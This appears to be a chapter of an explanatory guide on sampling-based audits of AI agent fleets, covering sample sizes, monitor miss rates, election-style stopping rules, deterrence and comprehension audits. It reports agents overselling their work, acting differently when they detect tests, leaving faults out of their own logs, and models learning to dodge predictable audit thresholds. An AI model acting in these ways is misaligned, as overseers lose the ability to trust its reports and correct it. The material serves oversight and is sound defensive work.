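Monitors don't flag most activity, and the team of five learns about that activity only through spot checks. If the team picks actions to check at random, it can estimate how often agents across the fleet go wrong, and the same number of checks gives about as precise an estimate for 20,000 agents as for 2,000. But a random sample will almost always miss a catastrophic action that happens only once.

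### The procedure

The team first has to decide whether to sample actions, tasks or agents. A single action takes two minutes to review, but some faults only become visible over a whole task. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe "overselling", where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it was, in 1.8% of real coding sessions. To recognise overselling, a reviewer has to compare the agent's claim with its work. If reviewing a whole task takes 20 minutes, the team can review 90 tasks a day, and at a rate of 1.8% it has an 80% chance of including at least one such case. For other questions, such as whether agents still need all their permissions, it makes more sense to sample agents. The team should also write down beforehand what counts as a bad action, so that nobody adjusts the definition to fit the results.

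Next, the team needs a complete list of these units. For actions, this can be the day's log, with entries numbered from 1 to 2,400,000. A random number generator then picks 900 of the numbers.

Taking the first 900 entries would be easier but can badly distort the result. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) audited an AI judge by checking the first rows of each sample. In one sample, five of the seven true cases were in the first 22 rows, which would happen by chance only about one time in 200. Those rows alone would have given a rate of 23% instead of 8%.

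Reviewers should judge each action before they learn what the monitor decided, because they may otherwise just agree with it. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write doctors' notes, reports that two clinicians confirmed nearly all the flagged errors they checked, but it couldn't rule out that they were just agreeing with the flags. Reviewers without help may miss a lot, though. The same paper cites a comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%, though some of the difference may be false alarms. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to record their own verdict first, then read the monitor's reasons and record any change of mind.

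Finally, the team should report an interval as well as its best estimate, because a handful of cases can't establish the total precisely. If it finds three bad actions among 900, the best estimate is 8,000 a day across the fleet, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,700 to 23,000.

### The chance of finding anything

Suppose a share *p* of all actions is bad. A randomly chosen action is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random actions are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is therefore

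1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If reviewers recognise only 13.6% of the bad actions they read, as in Anthropic's experiment, *p* in the formula becomes 0.136 × *p*. For 900 reviews, this gives:

| Share of actions that are bad | Bad actions a day | Chance of reading at least one | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24,000 | Over 99.9% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,400 | 59% | 12% |
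| 1 in 10,000 | 240 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Random audits are therefore better at finding common faults than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues use the same formula to plan audits of whether developers understand the work they are responsible for. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Choosing what to review by risk usually finds problems sooner. In *Hodoscope* (2026), guided selection needed 6 to 23 times less review than uniform sampling. But the team still needs some random reviews to estimate how common problems are.

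#### The rule of three

A day without any finds also provides information, because a high rate of bad actions would probably have shown up. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the team can ask which rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication and might conclude that they never would.

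If 900 reviews find no bad actions, the limit is 3/900, or one bad action in 300. A day with no findings could still include up to 8,000 bad actions. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of the bad actions they review, the limit rises to about 59,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone reading a report of zero events ask how many cases the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. The team's figure of 900 reviews gives the number of cases but not how thoroughly reviewers checked them.

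These limits are deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. If the team's tests put its catch rate between 10% and 18%, the team could use 10% and arrive at 80,000 bad actions. That number assumes bad luck in both the audit sample and the tests, so the team shouldn't present it as an ordinary 95% limit.

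Pooling a week's 6,300 reviews lowers the limit from 8,000 bad actions a day to about 1,100, provided the reviewers find no bad actions and would recognise any they read. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 actions, the team would need about 30,000 reviews, which takes 33 days. But the team changes each agent configuration once a week, so the result would average over about five versions, and most of the evidence would concern versions no longer in use.

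### What changes as the fleet grows

The margin of error for an estimated rate is roughly

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) )

where *N* is the number of actions in the whole fleet. *N* appears only in the last fraction, which is 0.9996 for 900 out of 2.4 million and gets even closer to 1 for larger fleets. The precision depends almost entirely on how many actions the team reviews. The fraction makes a real difference only if the sample is a sizeable part of the whole.

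Financial auditors rely on the same result. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on sampling, lists the size of a large population as having a "negligible effect" on the number of items to test. Lindeman and Stark calculate in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) that election auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California by checking about 97 of 13.7 million ballots, accepting a 10% risk of missing a wrong result.

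But at a given rate, the number of bad actions grows with the fleet. The table shows what 900 clean reviews a day imply for three fleets, if reviewers recognise every bad action.

| Agents | Actions a day | Highest plausible rate | Bad actions this allows | Chance of reading one particular action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240,000 | 1 in 300 | 800 | 1 in 267 |
| 2,000 | 2,400,000 | 1 in 300 | 8,000 | 1 in 2,667 |
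| 20,000 | 24,000,000 | 1 in 300 | 80,000 | 1 in 26,667 |

The last column is the team's coverage, which is also the probability that the team reads the one action in a day that would ruin the company. That probability falls tenfold whenever the fleet grows tenfold. The California audit doesn't face this problem, because a single misread ballot does almost no harm and the auditors only need to know whether there were enough errors to change the winner. Random sampling suits an operator with a similar question, such as whether its agents enter the wrong product code too often, but it is nearly useless for an operator that can't tolerate even one deleted database.

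An operator that wants to limit the number of bad actions, and not just their rate, has to increase its reviews in proportion to the number of agents. To keep the limit at 8,000 bad actions with 20,000 agents, it would need 9,000 reviews a day and 50 reviewers.

A sample of the whole fleet also reveals little about its smaller parts. In the California example, the 14 smallest counties together would have contributed about one ballot to the sample. A deployment with five agents would get about two of the team's 900 reviews a day. If the team wanted separate results for each of its 50 deployments, it could give each one 18 reviews a day, but a deployment whose 18 reviews found no errors could still have an error rate of up to 15%.

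### Agents that fail alike

A fault is easier to find if many agents share it. Suppose a fault spoils one in 50 of an affected agent's actions. If it affects all 2,000 agents, 2% of all actions are bad, and a random sample of 900 actions will almost certainly include some. If it affects only the 100 agents in one configuration, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is 59%. If it affects only one agent, the chance is 0.9%.

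Similar failures make a sample less informative when reviewers take many actions from the same agent. This is tempting, because a reviewer who has worked out what an agent is doing can read its next action faster. But the second action adds less new information if it is likely to be good or bad for the same reason as the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

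Here, *m* is the number of actions reviewed per agent. The correlation ρ measures how alike one agent's actions are, from 0 if they are no more alike than actions from different agents to 1 if they are all good or all bad. Suppose the team reviews 20 actions from each of 45 agents and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 900 reviews give about as much information as 188 independent ones. As a rough guide, if the reviews find no bad actions that day, there could still have been up to about 38,000, instead of the 8,000 possible if the reviews were independent.

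Drawing single actions at random from the full log avoids most of this loss, since 900 draws would cover about 725 different agents. Reading actions in groups of 20 would be better only if it let reviewers work more than 4.8 times as fast, at under 25 seconds per action. Lindeman and Stark similarly note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 single ballots drawn at random as from all the ballots in 100 randomly drawn precincts.

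Agents with the same task don't always fail in the same way, however. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran the same office tasks repeatedly, and the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task. Someone who tested that task once would probably have seen nothing wrong. Several other tasks had eight clean runs, but even that result is compatible with damage in up to 37% of runs. An operator therefore shouldn't check each type of task once and consider it safe.

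The sample also covers only the period the team drew it from. If a supplier redesigns its website tomorrow and all 2,000 agents misread the new order form, the team will have had no warning from today's clean sample.

### Estimating what a monitor misses

To learn how much a monitor misses, someone has to review a random sample of what it did not flag. The monitor's miss rate is the share of all bad cases that it failed to flag, which is easy to confuse with the share of bad cases in the sample. Calculating the miss rate also requires an estimate of how many bad cases the monitor did flag.

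*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) provides the necessary data. The researchers had an AI model check posts by agents on Moltbook for private information about their owners, then checked samples of its decisions by hand. Multiplying the share of real disclosures in each sample by the number of posts gives these totals:

| Model's verdict | Posts | Posts checked | Real disclosures among them | Estimated total |
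|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, high confidence | 6,220 | 376 | 331 | 5,480 |
| Disclosure, medium confidence | 3,381 | 224 | 132 | 1,990 |
| No disclosure | 33,480 | 361 | 6 | 560 |

The paper reports a false negative rate of 1.7% (6 of 361 sampled posts). But the model missed an estimated 560 of the roughly 8,000 real disclosures, or about 7%, which is about four times the reported rate. Because the sample contained only six misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. To be conservative, the paper's main analysis counts only the high-confidence verdicts. An operator that did the same with a monitor's alerts would miss almost a third of the disclosures.

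Smaller samples leave even more room for error. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* found four cases of mistreatment among 29 conversation turns that its detectors had passed. The confidence interval for that proportion runs from 5.5% to 30.6%, which the paper calls nominal because the turns were clustered. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applied the rule of three to an AI judge that checks answers against source documents. By that rule, the reviewers' sample was so small that the judge could still have missed errors in about 10% of the answers it passed.

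This method worked on Moltbook because about one in 60 unflagged posts was a miss. Dangerous actions are probably much rarer. In the running example, the fleet takes ten dangerous actions a day and the monitor misses about two of them, among nearly 2.4 million unflagged actions. Even if the team spent all 900 daily reviews on unflagged actions and recognised every dangerous one, it would find a miss only about once every three and a half years. A day of reviews that finds no misses therefore doesn't show whether the monitor misses two dangerous actions a day or thousands.

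According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and simulated attacks. For rare harms, an operator has to rely mostly on planted cases, but random samples remain useful for common harms that nobody thought to plant.

### When to stop

Financial auditors usually choose the sample size in advance. They set a tolerable rate, the highest share of errors they would accept, and pick a sample large enough to show that the true rate is probably lower. In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, a sample of 60 items with no errors is enough for a tolerable rate of 5%. This matches the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. With two or more errors, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% would be unacceptable.

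Auditors can look up the limits for other results in published tables. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives these upper limits:

| Items reviewed | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The table is valid only if the team fixes the sample size before it starts reviewing. Suppose the team wants to show that fewer than 1% of actions are bad. It reviews 300, finds one bad action, and extends the sample to 500, where one error is acceptable. Allowing this extension raises the probability of passing a fleet with a true error rate of 1% from 5% to about 7%, and allowing more extensions would raise it further.

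#### How election auditors do it

In a risk-limiting audit, election auditors compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's record until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong.

Lindeman and Stark give a simple stopping rule for a risk limit of 10%. The auditors may stop after *n* ballots if

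*n* ≥ (4.8 + 1.4(*o*₁ + 5*o*₂ − 0.6*u*₁ − 4.4*u*₂))/*m*

The margin *m* is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. The auditors count the ballots where the machine's reading overstated the lead by one vote (*o*₁) or two (*o*₂), and those where it understated the lead by one (*u*₁) or two (*u*₂). Errors in the winner's favour lengthen the audit, and errors against the winner shorten it by less. The 4.8 comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. The 3 becomes 2.3 because the accepted risk is 10% instead of 5%. That doubles to 4.6 because one misread ballot can change the lead by two votes, and a small allowance for errors brings it to 4.8.

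Merced County in California used this method after its November 2011 election, which included a race for mayor of the city of Merced:

1. The county scanned all 7,120 ballots and prepared a list of where each one was stored. Its voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so a doctoral student's software read the scans. It found the same winners.
2. The auditors put the software's readings online before the audit, so that anyone could check that nobody changed them afterwards.
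3. The leading candidate for mayor was 192 votes ahead, a margin of 2.7%. Without any errors, the auditors would need 4.8/0.027, or 178 ballots. They allowed for one error in each direction and drew 198.
4. Each of the four people present contributed two digits to a starting number, from which a public formula generated the 198 random ballot numbers.
5. The auditors read those ballots by hand. All of them matched the software's readings, so the audit stopped.

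If the auditors had found one error in the winner's favour and none against, they would have needed a sample of 230 ballots and could have drawn 32 more to reach it.

#### A stopping rule for agents

The team can use the same kind of test on a fleet, even though a fleet has no winner or runner-up. *RiLACS* (2021) describes risk-limiting audits as sequential tests, which auditors can stop as soon as they have enough evidence, without exceeding the accepted risk. Suppose the team wants to show that fewer than 1% of actions are bad, and expects the true rate to be about 0.2%. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, for each harmless action and by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, for each bad one. The team can stop if the score reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% when the true rate is 1% or higher.

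If reviewers find no bad actions, the score reaches 20 after 373 reviews, and each bad action they find adds about 200 reviews. The minimum is about 73 more reviews than a fixed sample would need, but the team can continue sampling if it needs to. With 900 reviews a day, it could find two bad actions and still finish the same day. As before, the result covers only bad actions that reviewers recognise. If they catch only 13.6% of bad actions, passing the test would show only that fewer than about 7% of actions are bad.

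Election auditors can resolve doubts by counting every ballot, but the team can't read every action, because one day's actions would take it more than seven years. It therefore has to decide beforehand what to do if the score doesn't reach 20. For instance, it could pause the configurations in which it found bad actions.

### How a sample can mislead

The most serious problems come from the list the sample is drawn from. If the log lacks 0.1% of the fleet's actions, 2,400 a day are missing, and all of them could be bad without the sample showing it. After a day when the sample contains no bad actions, the upper limit on the fleet's bad actions therefore rises from 8,000 to 10,400. The missing actions may also be worse than average, because an agent that has broken out of its normal environment may no longer write to the normal log.

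*AS 2315* points out that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. They have to sample a source that would include the omitted items, such as shipping documents when they suspect unrecorded sales. The team could likewise pick random payments from its bank statements, or random requests from its model provider's bills, and check whether each appears in the log.

Making a reliable list can take more work than the rest of the audit. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) estimates that counting the ballots in each batch to make this list takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large US states at moderate margins. The paper proposes saving most of that time by comparing the machine's exact but untrusted count with a rough but trustworthy one, such as an estimate from the ballots'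 weight, and then counting a few batches by hand. An operator could similarly compare its log with the number of requests on the provider's bill.

Duplicate identifiers are another danger. If several ballots carry the same number, they can all match one correct record, while false records that match no ballot go unchecked. Copies of an agent that share an identity could cause the same problem. Software can search an entire digital log for duplicates, provided the log is intact. Lindeman and Stark write that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

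Reviewers will sometimes draw an action whose record is missing or unreadable. Replacing it with another draw would leave out exactly the cases that someone may have wanted to hide. Both auditing standards generally count such an item as an error if the auditor can't test it in another way. If nine of the team's 900 sampled actions have no usable record and can't be checked another way, and the rest are fine, the sample's error rate is 1%, not zero.

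If agents or the people who run them can predict which actions will be reviewed, they can behave well only on those. A fixed interval can also coincide with a pattern in the work. If each agent takes 50 actions an hour and always ends the hour with a status report, a reviewer who takes every 50th action could end up reading only status reports. Merced's auditors prevented manipulation by choosing the starting number together after the readings were public. The team can do the same by closing each day's log before rolling dice for the starting number.

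An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI's models were much less likely to recognise tests built from real use than traditional tests. A random audit of past activity avoids this problem almost entirely, because the agent has already acted and its task was real. This advantage disappears if the team picks the agents in advance and switches on extra logging for them, since an agent might notice the logging. Random sampling also doesn't help if the agent writes its own log and leaves out what it did wrong. Reviewers should therefore check the results of some sampled actions directly, for example by asking a supplier what the agent ordered.

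## Choosing audits by risk and auditing the people in charge

A uniform random sample gives a status report the same chance of review as the deletion of a database. The team of five can improve on this by reviewing dangerous kinds of action more often, as long as it still samples some of the rest at random in case it has misclassified something harmful as harmless. Audits can deter violations, but the operator has to bear the penalty, because AI agents don't respond reliably to threats. Auditors can also test whether the people in charge understand what their agents produced, though nobody has tried this in practice.

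### Reviewing dangerous actions more often

In stratified sampling, the auditor sorts actions into classes and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 1% of the fleet's actions, or 24,000 a day, are irreversible ones, such as payments and deletions. Software can usually recognise these by the tool the agent uses. The team uses 600 of its 900 daily reviews for a random sample of irreversible actions and the other 300 for a random sample of the rest.

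| | Uniform sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of irreversible actions | About 9 | 600 |
| Coverage of irreversible actions | 0.0375% | 2.5% |
| Bad irreversible actions possible after a day without finds | 6,800 | 120 |
| Coverage of other actions | 0.0375% | 0.013% |
| Other bad actions possible after a day without finds | 8,000 | 24,000 |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every bad action they read. If they recognise only 13.6%, and the fleet takes ten dangerous, irreversible actions a day, the team would catch one about every 29 days instead of every five years.

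If all 900 reviews went to irreversible actions, the wait would fall to 20 days, but the team would never find out that it had misjudged a class of actions. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes an office agent that synchronised a marketing campaign. The step looked routine, but the draft contained internal prices and the platform belonged to another company. Software that sorts actions by tool would probably classify this as harmless. A misjudged class that makes up 1% of the remaining actions would turn up about three times a day in the 300 random draws, and one that makes up 1 in 10,000 would turn up about once a month.

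Sampling by risk can take more checks than sampling uniformly if the risk classification is bad. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests ways for a customer to check a model that another company has fine-tuned, by repeating selected training steps. Uniform sampling needed 900 checks to have a 90% chance of finding one planted anomaly among 1,000 steps. Stratified sampling needed 168, because the anomaly was among the 150 steps that looked suspicious. When the anomalies left no trace and were all among the steps that didn't look suspicious, stratified sampling needed 2% to 58% more checks than uniform sampling.

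The same division can help with automated checks. *LatentRiskBench* suggests checking actions with outside effects before they go ahead, and checking the rest later or by sampling. The paper's own check typically added 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028 per action. At that price, checking the team's irreversible actions would cost about $67 a day, compared with $6,700 for all 2.4 million actions.

#### Weighting the results

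Because the team reviews irreversible actions more heavily, it can't simply add up its finds. It has to multiply the rate in each class by that class's share of all actions. Suppose reviewers find 12 bad actions among the 600 irreversible ones (2%) and three among the other 300 (1%). The estimated rate for the fleet is

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.01%

or about 24,000 bad actions a day. Dividing 15 finds by 900 reviews would give 1.7%, or 40,000.

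The estimate depends almost entirely on the 300 draws from the larger class, so its margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as with 900 uniform draws. Each class *j* contributes roughly

*π*ⱼ² × *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ

to the variance, where *π*ⱼ is its share of all actions, *p*ⱼ its rate of bad actions and *n*ⱼ the number of reviews. A large class with few reviews therefore dominates.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how much the division of reviews matters. They simulated audits of a model's answers to exam questions, grouped into classes by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers checked, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each class got the same number of checks and 2.46 when the number was proportional to the size of the class. "Neyman allocation", which also gives more checks to classes where results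 vary more, reduced the error only to 2.41, and it requires knowing that variation in advance.

The models' confidence was often inaccurate, but the estimates were still correct on average because the auditor samples at random within each class and weights the results. Choi and colleagues warn against concentrating on low-confidence answers, because doing so can miss the errors a model makes with high confidence. An operator that reviews only the actions its monitor flags can miss the monitor's confident errors in the same way.

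With the rates above, Neyman allocation would give irreversible actions only about 13 of the team's 900 reviews. So the best way to divide reviews for measuring the fleet's error rate is almost the opposite of the best way to catch irreversible harm. Giving irreversible actions 600 reviews makes sense if one wrong payment matters far more than one wrong status report.

### Choosing test runs that fill gaps in the logs

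Logs of past actions are less useful after the team changes an agent's configuration, because the new version will encounter situations the old one rarely did. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) propose supplementing the old logs with a small number of test runs, or "probes", in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. Their method chooses how the probes behave so that they reach situations the new agent will often encounter but the logs rarely cover.

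The choice minimises

Ψ = Σ *d*(*s*,*a*)² / *q*(*s*,*a*)

where *d* is the share of its time the new agent will spend taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *q* is the share of the combined logs and probes that cover this. Ψ equals 1 if the data match the new agent's behaviour exactly, and rises steeply if something the agent does often is nearly absent from the data.

Suppose the old version spent 95% of its steps on orders and 5% on refunds, and the new one will divide its time equally. With the logs alone, Ψ is 0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05, or about 5.3. Adding an equal amount of data from test runs of the new agent lowers Ψ to 1.25. If the added data comes instead from probes that handle only refunds, Ψ falls to almost exactly 1. A probe may have to go through other steps to reach a refund, so the method considers only behaviour that is possible in the environment. It also updates its estimates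 and revises the plan after each round of probes.

Li and colleagues tried this on a small maze, a simulated moon lander and a driving simulator that used real traffic data. The table shows the typical error in the new agent's estimated score, in each task's own units.

| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Error, logs only | Error, running the new agent | Error, adaptive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
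| Maze | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Maze | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Moon lander | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The gain is largest when the auditor can run only a few probes. In one of the seven driving settings, simply running the new agent did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

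The method estimates average performance, so it won't reveal a rare disaster. Li and colleagues leave studying the worst outcomes to future work. Their agents also chose from a limited set of actions with known probabilities. A language-model agent works with free text, so someone would first have to group its situations into categories, and a poor grouping would distort the result. For the team of five, the method may become useful for checking whether a new configuration still does its ordinary work.

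### Audits of parties who can respond

A faulty agent doesn't become less faulty because someone might look, but an operator that expects a regulator's audit may change its behaviour. Suppose an operator gains *g* by letting its agents skip a required check, an audit exposes this with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. Breaking the rule is worth *g* − *pF* on average and obeying it is worth nothing, so the penalty deters a purely calculating operator if

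*p* × *F* ≥ *g*, or *F* ≥ *g*/*p*

At an audit probability of 2.5%, the penalty must be at least 40 times the gain to deter a violation. An operator that saves €1,000 by breaking a rule would have to risk losing €40,000, or about €2.7 million if the audit probability were 0.0375%. These figures assume that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise 13.6% of them, the required penalty at a 2.5% audit probability rises to 294 times the gain.

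Repeated violations are easier to deter if discovering one leads the regulator to the others. If an operator skips the check 100 times, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of those cases. A penalty slightly larger than the operator's total gain is then enough to deter it, provided the auditor recognises the violation.

#### A model of audits and penalties

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse a principal, such as a benefits office, that pays applicants according to what they report about themselves. The office announces how likely it is to audit each kind of report. An applicant who falsely makes claim *k* can expect

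pay(*k*) − *p*ₖ × pen(*k*)

where *p*ₖ is the audit probability and pen(*k*) the penalty. The office wants the best result it can guarantee, so the model assumes that applicants settle on whichever stable pattern of reports is worst for the office.

Applicants then tell the truth if their honest payment exceeds the value of the best lie, and the rest tell a lie that pays best. In one example, an honest low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2 and the penalty is 4. If the audit probability is *p*, lying pays 2 − 4*p* on average, so audits deter it only when *p* is above one quarter. At exactly one quarter, applicants are indifferent and may all lie, which leaves the office with a payoff of 0.25. Just above one quarter, everyone tells the truth and the payoff is almost 1.9. An auditor should therefore audit slightly more often than the break-even rate.

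If the office doubles every penalty, it can halve its audit probabilities without changing anyone's behaviour. But if the audit budget is too small, everyone making the highest claim remains a stable outcome, however the office distributes its audits. Suppose 24,000 parties could each gain from the same false claim and the penalty is 20 times the gain. The office needs more than 1,200 audits to rule out that outcome. With 600, it may deter nobody rather than half of them.

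Das and colleagues also ask whether the office does better by waiting for the reports and then adjusting its audits. Waiting gains it nothing if penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. A penalty of a fixed sum plus a multiple of the payment meets this condition. Applicants respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing, so an adjustable policy can't produce any behaviour that a fixed one couldn't. If penalties rise proportionally faster than payments, the proof no longer holds. The result concerns only deterrence, so an operator looking for faults in its own agents can still benefit from adjusting what it reviews.

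Operators of AI fleets are tempted to claim falsely that a deployment is low-risk, and they rarely gain by overstating risk. A regulator that wants to deter lies should therefore audit deployments that operators have declared harmless. To find the most serious harm, it should audit the ones declared dangerous. It probably needs both kinds of audit. The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a lie if there is one, and leaves unreliable audits to future work. That is a large gap, given how low human catch rates were in Anthropic's experiment.

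### Whether agents respond to penalties

Fines can deter an operator because it wants to keep its money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible equivalents for AI agents, such as lowering an agent's reward, making it less likely to be chosen for valuable transactions, or excluding it from a network. It cites a simulation of pricing algorithms in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. Those algorithms were still learning, partly from the penalty.

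Even in training, frequent audits seem to work better than severe ones. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models to please an imperfect automated grader. They audited some answers with better graders and penalized the models for scores their answers didn't deserve. Raising the audit probability from 2% to 20%, with the expected penalty held constant, raised the share of comparisons the model's answers won by about four percentage points, although the simple theory predicts equal deterrence. Rare, severe audits were barely better than none. So for a model in training, a 25% chance of a penalty four times the gain may well work better than a 2.5% chance of one 40 times the gain.

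Random audits were as effective per audit as targeted ones. Under targeted audits, Wang and colleagues also found slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold that would trigger an audit. This is an early sign that models can learn to avoid a predictable rule, and another reason for the team to keep some audits random.

An agent already in use usually doesn't learn from a fine in this way. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town where agents based on xAI's Grok could report and punish each other's crimes. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and a sanctioned agent typically committed its next crime one hour of game time later. The other agents did commit fewer crimes when reports became easier to prove. These results may not generalise, because all the agents used one model and the main offender's instructions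 had encouraged crime. The researchers also helped design the competing system, which blocked crimes in advance and did much better.

Threatening agents in their instructions can backfire. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to choose a supplier of printer toner under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest overall. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule when the instructions mentioned no penalty. It obeyed in only 34% of cases when they mentioned a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit, and always obeyed again when they mentioned a $7,200 fine and a likely audit. This fits the deterrence condition, since a fine equal to the gain can't deter a calculating party unless an audit is certain. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time, with or without the small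 fine.

Each setting had at most 25 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But an operator would be wise to state rules to its agents as plain commands and leave out the size of any fine. The operator should pay the fine, because it can change the agents' instructions, replace the model or shut the agents down.

### Testing what the responsible people understand

A fined operator can correct its agents only if its people know what the agents have been doing. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that knowledge directly with "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work. They designed the method for companies that use AI to automate their own AI research. The unit of audit is a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may come from hundreds of agent runs,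 but whoever directed the work and accepted the result has to answer for all of it.

#### How an audit works

The auditors can select a contribution because it is important or new, because few people seem to have looked at it based on the logs, or because its department has been neglected. They should also choose some at random, either overall or within each department, so that they can follow trends. After preparing for an audit, they may drop a case that looks well understood or low-risk, unless it was chosen at random.

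The auditors study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at such short notice that nobody has time to learn what they don't already know. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles an oral thesis defence. The people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI assistant to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

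For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions about it, but nobody has to know everything. The standard is highest for the design, the software's behaviour and the process that led to it. The participants must show that they understood the work when they accepted it, so learning it the night before the audit doesn't count. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can.

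The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the company must pause development of the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team closes the gap. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work also stops until it does. The company can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal.

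The number of audits can be small because the method is meant to detect a general loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 random audits per quarter a modest budget, and that is enough to detect a 25% failure rate with 99% probability. But if all 17 pass, up to 16% of the work could still be poorly understood. The calculation also assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding when they encounter it, and nobody has measured how often they do.

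#### Objections and replies

People may cram for an audit. Short notice and unannounced follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can ask for documents that show what people knew at the time. These measures should expose someone who has never looked at the work. They may not expose someone who understood half of it and learned the rest in two days, though the company would then at least have someone who understands it.

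The audits could also create scapegoats by blaming engineers for work they had no time to read. Bodkin and colleagues want to rule out disciplinary action and bad performance reviews, make understanding a shared duty, and place the consequences on the organisation. This gives engineers formal protection, but colleagues will still know whose project stopped a release. Management would also have to accept that people need time to understand the work, or the audits will only document a shortage of time that staff already know about.

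The auditors' independence is harder to secure. Internal auditors may face pressure not to delay a product, and external ones may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory external audits in which the company can't choose its auditor and a separate body oversees the auditors. For now, few organisations have the necessary expertise, and most of those rely on AI companies to let them in voluntarily. They have a strong reason to be lenient, because they could lose that access if they give a company a failing result.

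#### An untried method

No company has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors and no binding pauses. It would test whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, and whether measures such as the time people spend inspecting agents' output predict what those people understand. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood everything or the audits were too weak.

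They expect the pilot to take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting onboarding and access setup. At that rate, 17 audits a quarter would take the team of five about 116 hours, or 4% of its review time. Outside auditors would have to do the roughly 770 hours of auditing, both for independence and because the work would take up more than a quarter of the team's review time.

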